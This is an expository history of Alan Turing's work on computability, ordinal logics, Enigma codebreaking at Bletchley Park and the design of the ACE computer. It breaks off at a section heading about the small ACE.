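# Alan Turing: from mathematical logic to machine intelligence

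## What did Turing prove at Cambridge and Princeton?

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who gave the theory of computation its central definition, broke ciphers during the Second World War, and later designed an early computer and argued that machines could think. He entered King's College, Cambridge, in October 1931 to read mathematics, graduated in 1934 and became a Fellow of the college in March 1935, at 22. He was at Princeton University from September 1936 to the summer of 1938, took a PhD there, and then returned to his fellowship. When war began in September 1939, he moved to Bletchley Park, the headquarters of the British codebreakers. From 1945 he worked on the design of an electronic computer at the National Physical Laboratory in London, with a year away in Cambridge from October 1947. In October 1948 he became deputy director of the Computing Machine Laboratory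 at the University of Manchester, which created a readership for him in 1953. According to Hodges (2004), in *Turing, Alan Mathison*, he kept advising the government's codebreakers until 1952, when his trial for a homosexual relationship, then a crime, made him ineligible for secret work. He died on 7 June 1954, while still employed at Manchester.

### Hilbert's question

Turing came to logic through lectures that the Cambridge topologist Max Newman gave in 1935. They covered the German mathematician David Hilbert's programme to set mathematics out as a formal system, with axioms and rules of inference so exact that anyone could check a proof without knowing what the symbols meant. According to Hodges's *Alan Turing* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing learned two things there. One was Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system with a mechanical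 list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The other was a question Gödel had left open, the Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"): is there a definite method for deciding whether any given formula of logic is provable?

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, distinguished his result from Gödel's. If every formula or its negation had a proof, a machine could list all possible proofs in order and would eventually find one for either the formula or its negation. Gödel had shown that some formulas have neither proof, so this search may never end. But another method might still have been able to decide which formulas are provable.

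A mathematician could answer "yes" to Hilbert's question by producing one method that worked, but answering "no" required an exact account of what a method is, because he had to rule out every method, including those nobody had yet thought of. Turing worked on the problem alone for about a year and showed Newman his result in April 1936.

### A person with squared paper

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing began by imagining such a person writing symbols on squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book, and then removed everything the calculation didn't need. A long strip of squares could replace the two-dimensional page. The number of different symbols had to be finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The person could also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can tell 9999999999999999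 from 999999999999999 without counting the digits.

The person's "states of mind" must also be finite in number, for the same reason as the symbols. In an elementary step, the person changes one symbol or looks at a different square within some fixed distance, and may also change state of mind. The person's next step depends only on the present state of mind and the symbols in view.

Turing offered a way to avoid referring to states of mind, which might seem out of place in a mathematical definition. The person calculating could stop after any step, leave a written note explaining how to continue, and come back later. The note replaces the state of mind, so everything that matters about the calculation is on paper.

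A Turing machine does this person's work. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules governs it. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table gives what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, sets out its table in ordinary letters:

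| State | Scanned square | Operations | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
| d | blank | move right | a |

The machine starts in state a on a blank tape. The first row applies, so it prints 0, moves one square right and enters state b. In state b it leaves the square blank, moves right and enters state c. There it prints 1, moves right and enters state d. In state d it leaves the square blank, moves right and returns to state a. It is now on another blank square, four squares from where it began, so the cycle repeats without end. Turing deliberately left the gaps because he reserved alternate squares for rough notes, which a machine may erase, though this machine is too simple to need any.

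Turing built the paper around computable numbers, which he defined as numbers whose digits some machine can keep printing forever. One example is the binary fraction 0.010101..., which equals one third. He showed that π, e and all real algebraic numbers are also computable. An infinite string of digits can therefore have a finite description, which is the table of the machine that prints it.

### One machine for every table

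A table of rules is itself a piece of writing, and Turing turned it into a number. He wrote each row as a short string giving the state, the scanned symbol, the symbol to print, the move and the next state. States become D followed by one or more As, so that a is DA and b is DAA. Symbols become D followed by Cs: a blank is D, 0 is DC and 1 is DCC. The first row above comes out as DADDCRDAA. A last substitution (1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D, 5 for R, and 7 for the semicolon between rows) makes this 313325311, and the whole table becomes

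31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

Turing called this the machine's description number. Anyone can recover the machine's table from it, so no two machines share a number. One sequence of digits can have many description numbers, however, because adding a useless row to a table changes the number but not the output. One can therefore list all possible machines in order of their description numbers. There are too many real numbers for any such list, so nearly all of them are uncomputable.

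The coding also allows one machine to work from another's table. Turing's universal machine starts with the coded table of some machine M on its tape, along with a record of M's starting state and the symbol M is scanning. If M is the machine above, the record reads "state a, blank". The universal machine searches the coded table for the row that begins with that pair, finds the instruction to print 0 and move right, prints 0, and writes a new record showing state b and the new position. Then it searches again. Its own table is the same for every M, because M's table is on the tape. Turing wrote out the universal table in full, with some slips that Donald Davies later corrected. The tape holds instructions and data in the same form, an idea Turing used nine years later when he planned a real computer.

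### What no machine can decide

Turing called a machine circle-free if it prints 0s and 1s without end, and circular if it prints only finitely many. The word "circular" is slightly misleading, because a circular machine may never repeat itself. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, imagine a program that prints a digit whenever it finds a new pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two). If there were only finitely many such pairs, the program would count as circular, but it would go on searching through larger and larger numbers.

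Turing reached his main theorem through an apparent paradox. Georg Cantor had shown in the nineteenth century that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. His method builds a new sequence from any such list by taking the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal, and swapping each 0 for 1 and each 1 for 0. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place. If the list contains every computable sequence, the new sequence seems computable, since there is a recipe for it, yet it cannot be on the list.

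Turing pointed out that the error lies in assuming a machine could follow the recipe. It would first have to identify which description numbers belong to circle-free machines, or it would eventually get stuck on one that never produced the digit it needed. The paradox therefore becomes a proof that no machine can determine which machines are circle-free. Turing thought this proof sound but feared it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave a second proof that shows exactly where the contradiction arises.

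Suppose there is a machine D that takes any description number and correctly reports, after finitely many steps, whether it belongs to a circle-free machine. Combine D with the universal machine to make a new machine, H, which works through the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each number N it does the following:

1. It runs D on N.
2. If D reports that N does not describe a circle-free machine, H goes on to the next number.
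3. If D reports that N does, and N is the *r*-th such number so far, H simulates machine N until *r* digits have appeared, and prints the *r*-th of them.

H therefore prints the diagonal itself, with no digits swapped. D always finishes, and H simulates only machines that are certain to keep printing, so every stage ends and H is circle-free.

But H has its own table, and hence a description number, K, which it eventually reaches. D cannot report that K is circular, because H is circle-free. So D must report that K is circle-free, and H must then simulate machine K, which is H itself, until *r* digits have appeared. The first *r* − 1 cause no difficulty, since H has already printed them. The *r*-th is the digit H is currently computing. To find it, the simulated H works its way up to K and begins another simulation, and so on without end. The digit never appears and H prints nothing more,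 which makes H circular. Both possible reports from D are therefore wrong, so D cannot exist.

Hamkins and Nenu show that this result differs from the unsolvability of the halting problem, which many textbooks say Turing proved. The halting problem is to tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. The word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper, and he meant his machines to run for ever. The familiar halting argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Deciding which machines are circle-free is strictly harder than deciding which programs halt, so proving it impossible is a weaker result. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, partly because the theorem he proved next is essentially the unsolvability of the halting problem.

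### The answer to Hilbert

That theorem concerns a simpler question, whether a given machine ever prints a 0. Suppose a machine E could always decide this. For any machine M, let M1 be the same machine except that it prints some other symbol in place of its first 0. Let M2 do this with its first two 0s, and so on. A machine G could then apply E to M, M1, M2 and the rest in turn, and print a 0 only if it found one that never prints a 0. It would find one exactly when M prints only finitely many 0s, so applying E to G would show whether M prints infinitely many. The same method works for 1s, and the two results together would show whether M is circle-free. No machine can decide that, so E cannot exist either.

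Turing could then address Hilbert's question by translating machines into logic. For each machine M he constructed a formula that means, roughly, "at some stage a 0 appears on M's tape". Its few predicates express that a given square bears a given symbol at a given stage, that the machine is scanning that square, that the machine is in a given state, and that one stage follows another. Each row of M's table becomes a clause of the formula.

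Turing then proved two lemmas. If M prints a 0, the formula has a proof, because one can derive each stage of M's run from the stage before until the 0 appears. Conversely, if the formula has a proof, it is true, so M prints a 0. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore also decide which machines print a 0. Since no machine can do that, no machine can solve the Entscheidungsproblem.

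In a 1937 correction to the printed argument, Turing fixed formal errors in the formula and dealt with an awkwardness in his definition of a computable number. Neither repair affected the conclusion. Hamkins and Nenu illustrate the problem with the definition by adding 0.222... and 0.777.... A machine that reads the two numbers digit by digit cannot safely print even the first digit of the total, because a later digit might force a carry that turns 0.999... into 1.000....

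### Church's definition and Turing's

Strictly, Turing had shown only that no Turing machine can solve the problem. To conclude that no method can, we must also accept that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by a purely mechanical method. This claim is now called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the Princeton logician Alonzo Church.

Church had independently reached the same negative answer a few months earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. He worked with the lambda calculus, a notation for calculating by repeatedly substituting one expression into another. It represents numbers as operations, so the number 2 is the operation of applying a function twice. Church proposed that the functions that can be calculated mechanically are exactly those definable in this notation. News of his result reached Cambridge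 as Turing was finishing his paper, and delayed it. In August 1936 Turing added an appendix outlining a proof that his definition and Church's cover the same sequences, and the paper came out in two parts that November and December.

Although the two definitions are equivalent, Turing's was more convincing. He started from what a person with pencil and paper can do and argued at each point that his restrictions left nothing out. Church's definition relied on substitution in formulas, and nothing about substitution shows that every mechanical procedure can be reduced to it. Church acknowledged Turing's advantage in his 1937 review of the paper, where he introduced the name "Turing machine" and remarked that a human calculator with explicit instructions is in effect one of these machines. Church's proposal had not persuaded Gödel, but Turing's did. In a remark that New World Encyclopedia's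 *Alonzo Church* reproduces, Gödel wrote that Turing had established the correct definition of mechanical computability "beyond any doubt".

Turing was more guarded. He conceded that any argument for the claim must ultimately appeal to intuition, since the claim links an exact notion to an informal one. He supported it with equivalence proofs and a long list of numbers that his machines can compute. It remains a thesis rather than a theorem, though nobody has found a mechanical method that his machines cannot carry out.

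Scholars disagree about how far the Church–Turing thesis reaches. Copeland holds that Church and Turing were speaking only of human calculators and never meant to set a limit on what machines can do. Hodges replies in *Turing* (Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science, 2002) that Church's own review described any machine of finite size with finite working parts. Turing neither endorsed that description nor objected to it. His 1936 argument is about a person following rules, so his text better supports the narrower reading. The paper leaves open whether the rest of what a mind does also falls within the limit.

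### Beyond the rules

According to Copeland's introduction to the doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals (1938)*, Turing failed to win a visiting fellowship to Princeton in 1935, but decided to go when he learned of Church's work there. He sailed on 23 September 1936, intending to stay for a year. The offer of a fellowship for a second year led him to begin a PhD under Church.

In his thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) returned to Gödel's theorem, which he had set aside in the 1936 paper. Gödel's proof shows that a system of logic L is incomplete by exhibiting a truth that L cannot prove. Adding that truth to L as an axiom gives a stronger system, L1, which has an unprovable truth of its own, and this leads to L2, L3 and so on. Turing continued the process beyond this infinite sequence. The system Lω contains everything provable in any of the earlier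 systems, but it is still incomplete, so Lω+1 follows. Mathematicians call the labels on this extended sequence ordinals, and Turing called a scheme that assigns a logic to each of them an ordinal logic. He asked whether every truth of a certain kind can be proved in one of these logics.

In his thesis, Turing chose to work with statements of the form "this calculable function takes the value zero infinitely often". Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, both unproved at the time, can be put in this form. He showed that each such statement is equivalent to the claim that a particular machine is circle-free. The thesis therefore dealt with the problem of whether a machine is circle-free, which he had proved in 1936 that no machine could solve.

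Turing proved a partial completeness theorem for simpler statements, those asserting that every number passes some routine check. Fermat's last theorem is an example. One of his ordinal logics proves every true statement of this form by stage ω+1. Turing commented that the theorem was "of no value". Using an ordinal logic requires writing down a formula that stands for an ordinal, and the same ordinal has many formulas. Turing's proof relies on a specially made formula that stands for an ordinal only if the statement to be proved is true, so anyone who accepts that the formula stands for an ordinal has already assumed the statement. Aaronson (2011), in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, reconstructs the result for the statement that a given machine runs forever, and stage ω+1 is enough there too.

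Solomon Feferman, the logician who revived the subject, regards this as the central weakness. In *Ordinal logics* (1998), he observes that everything depends on how the ordinals are represented, and that without a principled way to choose a representation, an ordinal logic is of doubtful use for its purpose. Research lapsed until the late 1950s. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, describes the results as equivocal and perhaps disappointing to Turing.

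A short section of the thesis had a more lasting influence. Turing imagined a device, which he called an oracle, that could settle any statement of his chosen kind. He specified only that it "cannot be a machine". A Turing machine can consult the oracle by entering a special state. The oracle then takes a formula from the tape, and the machine enters one of two other states depending on whether the answer is yes or no. Turing applied his 1936 proof to these assisted machines and showed that none of them can decide which assisted machines are circle-free, so there are problems that they cannot solve even with the oracle. Logicians could now compare unsolvable problems by asking which would become solvable given the answers to others.

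Turing explained the purpose of ordinal logics near the end of his paper on them. He wrote that mathematical reasoning combines intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning". These are often right but not always, an admission that bears on his later answer to those who used Gödel's theorem against machine intelligence. Ingenuity arranges propositions, figures and drawings so that each intuitive step is hard to doubt. A formal logic reduces the need for intuition by fixing in advance which steps are allowed, and before Gödel some had hoped to remove the need altogether. Once that hope had gone, Turing wanted a logic that would show where intuition enters. In an ordinal logic, it enters only when the mathematician recognises that a formula stands for an ordinal, and every other step is mechanical. In principle, "ingenuity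 is replaced by patience", as Turing put it, because a machine can list all the proofs until the one needed appears.

Scholars disagree about how important these pages are. Hodges, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most commentators follow Feferman, who in 1988 called the thesis a diversion from the main line of Turing's work. Hodges himself sees continuity. In his view, Turing analysed the mind as it follows a rule in 1936, and in 1938 he turned to what the mind does when it is not following one, such as seeing the truth of a statement that cannot be proved from the rules. Newman gave this reading some support after Turing's death by comparing the oracle to a mathematician "having an idea".

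Newman's comparison cannot be exact, as Hodges acknowledges. The oracle answers every question of its kind instantly and correctly, which no mathematician can do. The technical record also supports Feferman, because Turing did not build on ordinal logics, and neither computers nor the later work on machine intelligence needed them. But Turing's interest could have outlasted the results, and the discussion of intuition is hard to explain unless he cared about what mathematicians do when rules are not enough. That discussion takes up about three of the paper's nearly seventy pages, and it describes intuition without trying to explain it. Turing did not say what happens physically when a mathematician sees that something is true, and the word "brain" does not appear in his writing of these years.

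## What did Turing do at Bletchley Park?

In his paper on ordinal logics, Turing had separated the intuitive steps of a proof from the mechanical ones. Codebreaking called for a similar division, in which a person guessed what a message said and a machine could then test whether the guess was possible. Turing began studying the German cipher machine Enigma, mostly alone, some months before he moved to Bletchley Park in September 1939.

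### The Enigma machine

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of 26 lamps in place of paper. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and three rotors to a reflector, which sent it back through the rotors and the plugboard by a different path to light the lamp for the cipher letter. Each rotor was a wheel with 26 electrical contacts on each face, connected by wires in a scrambled order. The right-hand rotor turned one place at every keystroke and occasionally advanced the middle one, which occasionally advanced the left-hand one, so the substitution changed from letter to letter. A recipient whose machine had the same settings could type in the cipher text and read the original from the lamps.

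Carter, in *The Turing Bombe*, counts the possible Enigma settings. The German army and air force used three rotors from a set of five, which gave 60 possible orders. For each order the rotors had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions. The plugboard swapped letters in pairs, and there were about 150 million million ways to choose ten pairs. Together these give about 1.58 × 10²⁰ settings, mostly because of the plugboard. However, the reflector introduced two weaknesses. If A became Q at some setting, then Q became A, and no letter could become itself.

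### The Polish method

Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, began to reconstruct Enigma's rotor wiring in late 1932, with help from documents that a German informant had given French intelligence. Copeland writes in *Enigma* that the bureau read German army messages regularly from 1933 to the end of 1938. Early in 1938 it was decoding about three quarters of the Enigma messages it intercepted.

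The Poles exploited a German precaution against poor radio reception. Before each message, the operator chose three letters as the starting position of the rotors and sent them to the recipient in cipher, typing them twice, for example as RBGRBG. The first and fourth cipher letters therefore stood for the same letter. If they were also identical, as in WAHWIK, the Poles knew that the rotors had produced W from one letter at two positions three steps apart, which only some rotor positions allow. In 1938 they built the bomba, a motor-driven set of six linked Enigma replicas, which took about two hours to search all 17,576 positions for three such coincidences at once. The bomba did not account for the plugboard, so it worked only when the plugboard had left the relevant letters unchanged.

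In December 1938 the Germans increased the set of rotors from three to five, and the Poles did not have enough equipment to search ten times as many orders. In July 1939 they showed British and French codebreakers everything they had. Dillwyn Knox, who led the British work on Enigma, said that the Germans might at any moment stop typing the three letters twice. The German army and air force stopped on 1 May 1940. By then Turing had designed a machine that did not depend on the repetition.

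### How the bombe worked

Turing's machine, the bombe, started from a crib, a piece of plain text that codebreakers guessed corresponded to a given piece of cipher text. They could often find cribs because German operators repeated themselves. Weather stations opened their messages with stock phrases, and one station reported "beacons lit as ordered" every evening. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so a codebreaker could slide the guessed words along the cipher text and rule out any alignment where both had the same letter in the same position.

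This left the plugboard, which Turing dealt with by looking for loops of letters. Turing (1999), in *Turing's Treatise on Enigma*, an edition of a manual he wrote in 1940, uses a crib that begins with the German word *keine* ("no"):

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | K | E | I | N | E |
| Cipher text | D | A | E | D | A |

E becomes A at position 2 and again at position 5, which makes a loop from E to A and back to E. The plugboard swaps E with another letter, which we can call E's partner, before the signal enters the rotors. Whatever the plugboard setting, the rotors must turn E's partner into A's partner at position 2 and A's partner back into E's at position 5.

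A codebreaker can therefore choose a rotor order and starting position, find out from a replica what the rotors do at each step, and test a guess about the plugboard. With the rotor wiring in Turing's example, the test runs as follows:

1. Assume that E's partner is X.
2. At position 2 the rotors turn X into N, so A's partner must be N.
3. At position 5 the rotors turn N into W, so E's partner must be W.

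E cannot have two partners, so the assumption is false. If E's partner is L, the rotors turn L into H at position 2 and H back into L at position 5, so there is no contradiction. A contradiction rules out only one pairing, but if all 26 possible partners for E lead to contradictions, no plugboard setting is compatible with the crib, and the codebreaker can reject the rotor position.

One loop is a weak test, since ten of the 26 possible partners pass it in Turing's example and only L is correct. Turing calculated that each independent loop reduces the number of chance matches by a factor of 26. A single rotor order has 17,576 positions and 26 possible partners for each, or 456,976 combinations, so about 26 would pass three loops by chance.

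The bombe made these deductions electrically. Its operators connected replicas of Enigma's rotors in chains that matched the loops, and fed current into the wire for the assumed partner. Turing meant the prototype to test all 26 possible partners at once, but the extra apparatus was not ready in time, so the prototype tested them one after another, which was slow. The improved design connected the end of each chain back to its beginning, so that the false conclusion W became a new assumption, which led to O, then to F, and so on. These false conclusions are useful because every deduction also works in reverse, so a false pairing can never lead to the true one. With enough loops, the current at a wrong rotor position usually spreads to all 26 wires. At the right position, it reaches every wire except the true partner's or, if the first assumption was true, only the true partner's. The bombe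 stopped whenever the current did not reach all 26 wires, and someone then checked that position by hand.

Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, saw that the bombe could also use the fact that partners are mutual, so that if E's partner is X, then X's partner is E. His diagonal board was a 26 × 26 grid of terminals, with a wire joining the terminals for each such pair of statements, so every deduction produced a second one. Joan Clarke, a mathematician who worked with Turing, remembered Turing jumping up to say that the board would let the machine test all 26 partners at once. The board also removed the need for three loops, which few cribs contained. By Turing's figures, a crib that linked 16 different letters without any loop would produce only about one accidental stop per rotor order.

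Harold Keen, chief engineer of the British Tabulating Machine Company, turned the design into a working machine. A standard bombe had 36 sets of three drums, about ten miles of wire and a million soldered connections, and it ran through all 17,576 positions in about 18 minutes. The prototype arrived in March 1940, and the first bombe with a diagonal board followed in August. About 200 were running by the end of the war. Unlike the universal machine of 1936, a bombe could do only one kind of job, and it did no arithmetic. Durand-Richard and Guillot (2020), in *Turing et la cryptanalyse*, describe it as logical reasoning in material form.

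### Weighing evidence against the naval Enigma

The German navy took more care. Its operators chose three rotors from eight, which gave 336 possible orders. Zabell (2023) calculates in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that one bombe would have needed about 112 hours to try them all. The operators also disguised the starting position of each message with secret tables that replaced letters two at a time. Nobody at Bletchley Park was working on naval Enigma when Turing arrived, which attracted him because "I could have it to myself". By the end of 1939 he had worked out how the disguise was done, using about a hundred messages from May 1937 whose starting positions the codebreakers already knew.

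On the same night Turing invented Banburismus, a method for identifying the right-hand rotor, and if possible the middle one, before using a bombe. Knowing the right-hand rotor alone cut the number of possible rotor orders from 336 to 42. The method is named after Banbury, where printers made the sheets of paper for it.

The method compared pairs of messages. If two machines pass through the same rotor positions, they make the same substitutions, so wherever the two plain texts have the same letter, the cipher texts do too. In German naval messages this happens at about one place in 17, compared with one in 26 for unrelated cipher texts. Codebreakers slid one message along another and looked for an alignment with too many matches to be chance.

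Correctly aligning two messages helped identify the right-hand rotor, because rotors I to V each moved the next rotor at a different letter. Suppose one message starts at AAA and another at AAH. After seven letters the first machine should also be at AAH, and the two cipher texts should then agree unusually often. But if rotor II is on the right, the first machine will be at ABH instead, because rotor II moves its neighbour as it passes from E to F. The extra matches won't appear in that case, so finding them rules out rotor II. In practice the navy's disguise also concealed how far apart the two starting positions were, so the codebreakers had to try as many as 50 alignments for each pair of messages and needed an accurate way to tell a real match from luck.

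In a wartime paper that remained secret until 2012, Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, set out the rule they used:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a theory before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Turing made the calculation easier with a unit he called the deciban. The weight of a piece of evidence in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so codebreakers could add scores instead of multiplying ratios.

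Suppose a theory starts with odds of 1 to 100, or −20 decibans, and ten independent clues are each twice as likely if the theory is true. Each clue adds 10 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 decibans, so all ten add about 30 and bring the total to about 10 decibans, or odds of about 10 to 1. Multiplication gives the same answer, since 2¹⁰ ÷ 100 = 10.24. In Banburismus, the match rates of one in 17 and one in 26 mean that each matching letter adds about 1.8 decibans and each mismatch subtracts about 0.1. Turing's full scoring system also allowed for matches in a row, which are common because messages share whole words.

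The arithmetic still depended on judgement. In one of Turing's examples, three messages all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. He put the initial chance that this was a rule of the cipher at about one in five million, partly by guesswork. A random pair of letters would be VG once in 676 times, so three such messages raise the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. Turing pointed out that the calculation was partly fallacious, because it considered only two theories and there could always be others nobody had thought of.

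In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, I. J. Good (1979) credits Turing as one of several independent inventors of sequential analysis, in which the investigator adds up evidence as it arrives until it is strong enough to settle the question. Good, who became Turing's statistical assistant in 1941, halved the work of Banburismus by rounding scores to the nearest half-deciban. He thought a deciban or half-deciban was about the smallest change in evidence a person can notice.

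### Hut 8 and the Atlantic

Turing set up Hut 8, the naval Enigma section, in 1940, but it could make little progress without the German navy's letter tables. In March 1941 a British raiding party captured the Enigma settings for February from a German trawler off Norway, and Hut 8 used them to reconstruct the tables. The Royal Navy then captured the settings for June and July. During those two months Hut 8 decoded messages within an hour of receiving them, so the Admiralty could steer convoys away from U-boats. In the first 23 days of June, U-boats in the North Atlantic sighted no convoys.

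In October 1941 the codebreakers complained directly to Winston Churchill about shortages, and Zabell reports that Hut 8 then got almost all the staff and equipment it wanted. But in 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic U-boats, and Hut 8 could not read their messages for eleven months. Banburismus continued until September 1943, when there were enough bombes to do without it. Hugh Alexander, who succeeded Turing as head of the hut, wrote that "if anyone was indispensable to Hut 8 it was Turing".

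The common estimate that breaking Enigma may have shortened the war in Europe by about two years comes from F. H. Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, who had worked at Bletchley Park. As Copeland explains, Hinsley argued that if U-boats had dominated the Atlantic, the Allies might have had to put off the Normandy landings until 1946. His figure depends on what the Allies would have done without the decoded messages, which nobody can check.

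### America, speech and electronics

By the end of 1941 Turing was running out of theoretical problems in naval Enigma. In 1942 he worked on Tunny, a machine that enciphered German army teleprinter messages. He invented the pencil-and-paper method that Bletchley Park used that July to read current Tunny messages for the first time. He left for the United States in November according to Copeland, or in October according to Durand-Richard and Guillot. There he worked with the US Navy's codebreakers and the engineers building American bombes. He returned in March 1943 and advised on scientific policy. At the end of that year he moved to Hanslope Park, where he worked on enciphering speech automatically until the war ended.

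Turing had already come across electronics through the bombe. Engineers at Pye, a Cambridge company, had tried to test all 26 plugboard partners at once with thyratrons, gas-filled valves that switch current without moving parts. Turing thought they would probably have succeeded with a few more months, but the mathematical solution came first. Tony Sale's *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park* records that later bombes successfully used thyratrons, which were about 100 times faster than relays.

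The Post Office engineer Tom Flowers designed Colossus, the electronic machine that people often mistakenly attribute to Turing. It was intended for use against Tunny, in a section run by Turing's former lecturer Max Newman. Durand-Richard and Guillot trace the mistake to hero worship and long secrecy, which led people to confuse Colossus with the bombes and with Turing's abstract machine of 1936.

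Turing's statistical methods reached Newman's section when Good moved there in September 1943. One task there was to find the right setting of two Tunny wheels among 1,271 possibilities. Staff had been relying on scores that a wrong setting would reach only once in 30,000 trials. Dividing 30,000 by 1,271 suggested odds of about 23 to 1 that such a setting was right. That calculation ignored how likely the right setting was to produce the same score. The true odds were nearer 3 to 1, and Zabell found almost the same figure in a modern simulation.

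### Chess and secrecy

Colleagues later recalled that from 1941 Turing talked with them about how a machine might play chess. They included Alexander, a British champion, and Good, a former champion of Cambridgeshire. The problem also resembled their codebreaking, in which Good says Turing certainly used search trees. A search tree sets out the available choices, then what could follow from each, and so on, much as a chess player considers a move, the possible replies and the answers to those. A chess machine would also need some way of judging positions, because a bad move doesn't produce the kind of contradiction that usually reveals a wrong rotor position.

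Turing could not mention this experience in public. People who had worked at Bletchley Park could say only that they had been at the Foreign Office, and his mother knew little more when she published a biography of him in 1959. Good explained the deciban in a 1950 book and credited Turing, but compared it to the decibel and left out Banburismus. Britain did not lift its ban on discussing the codebreaking until 1974. Those who disputed Turing's claims for machine intelligence in the late 1940s and early 1950s therefore had no way of knowing that he had spent much of the war using machines to test guesses.

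## How did designing a computer lead Turing to the idea of a learning machine?

John Womersley, superintendent of the new Mathematics Division at the National Physical Laboratory, had read Turing's 1936 paper before the war and bought a few relays to experiment with a machine based on it. Relays were too slow, and war work soon took up his time. By 1945 wartime electronics were fast enough. Womersley met Turing that June and persuaded him to join the laboratory. Turing started on 1 October, and by the end of the year he had designed the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, a stored-program computer. Such a computer holds its instructions in the same memory as its data and can alter them.

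### The design of the ACE

Turing explained the problem of memory to the laboratory's Executive Committee in March 1946, according to minutes that Copeland and Proudfoot reproduce in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*. Teleprinter tape could store about ten million binary digits (0s and 1s) for £1, but finding a particular one might take minutes. Electronic valves could supply a digit within a microsecond, but £1 paid for only one or two.

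As a compromise, Turing chose the acoustic delay line, a device used in radar. A crystal at one end of a tube of mercury turned electrical pulses into sound waves, and a crystal at the other end turned the waves back into pulses. An amplifier then restored the pulses' shape and sent them round again. A pulse stood for 1 and a gap for 0. About a thousand digits could circulate in each tube for as long as they were needed, and any digit came round within a millisecond.

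At a million pulses a second, the ACE would multiply two ten-figure numbers in 500 microseconds, about 20,000 times as fast as an ordinary calculating machine. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematical physicist on the committee, pointed out that it would need only 2,000 valves, compared with 18,000 in the American electronic calculator ENIAC, and would hold 6,000 numbers, compared with ENIAC's 20. Turing estimated the cost at £11,200, but Womersley thought £60,000 to £70,000 more likely.

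Turing called programs "instruction tables". An ACE program consisted of transfers, such as moving the contents of temporary store 15 to temporary store 16. Some stores did arithmetic, such as the adding store, which summed two numbers sent to it. Turing preferred to carry out complicated operations with longer programs rather than extra equipment. He spaced the instructions around the delay lines so that each one emerged just as the machine was ready for it. He planned "subsidiary tables", now called subroutines, for jobs that recur in many programs. Before starting one, the machine would store its place in the main table so that it could return there.

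Because the memory held instructions as numbers, a program could do arithmetic on them. Turing used this to let the machine choose between two instructions. To carry out instruction X if a digit D is 0 and instruction Y if D is 1, the machine calculates D × Y + (1 − D) × X and carries out the result. The program therefore writes part of itself as it runs, and in 1947 Turing proposed this ability as a mechanism for learning.

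### Did von Neumann draw on Turing?

Turing advised his readers to study the ACE report with the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which the mathematician John von Neumann had written in the spring of 1945 about a planned successor to ENIAC. Like Turing, von Neumann put the instructions in memory, and Turing borrowed some of his notation and his diagram of an adding circuit. The designs otherwise differed greatly. The EDVAC had a central unit for arithmetic, whereas the ACE distributed the operations among its stores. Von Neumann wrote little about electronics or programming, while Turing supplied circuit designs and sample programs.

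The logician Martin Davis argued in *The Universal Computer* (2000) that von Neumann had drawn on Turing's 1936 paper. Von Neumann had worked in logic and knew Turing at Princeton. To test the EDVAC design, he wrote a program that sorted data instead of doing numerical calculations, and he concluded that the machine was very nearly "all-purpose". Davis attributed this concern with generality to the influence of Turing's universal machine.

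Copeland and Proudfoot also cite the physicist Stanley Frankel, who worked with von Neumann. Frankel recalled that von Neumann urged him to study Turing's 1936 paper in about 1943 or 1944, and that von Neumann credited Turing with the fundamental idea of the computer. In 1946 von Neumann wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener about Turing's proof that a single definite mechanism can be universal.

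However, the *First Draft* does not mention Turing, and Frankel was recalling events from decades earlier. The ENIAC engineers also had a practical reason to store instructions electronically, because changing ENIAC's task meant re-routing cables by hand. One of them, Presper Eckert, had proposed using the delay line as a memory.

Davis is probably right that von Neumann knew what Turing had proved and that it made him confident one fixed machine could do any calculation. But he could not have learned how to build one from the 1936 paper. Turing explained in draft notes for the ACE report why the tape described in that paper would not work as a practical memory.

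### Why the laboratory built only a small ACE

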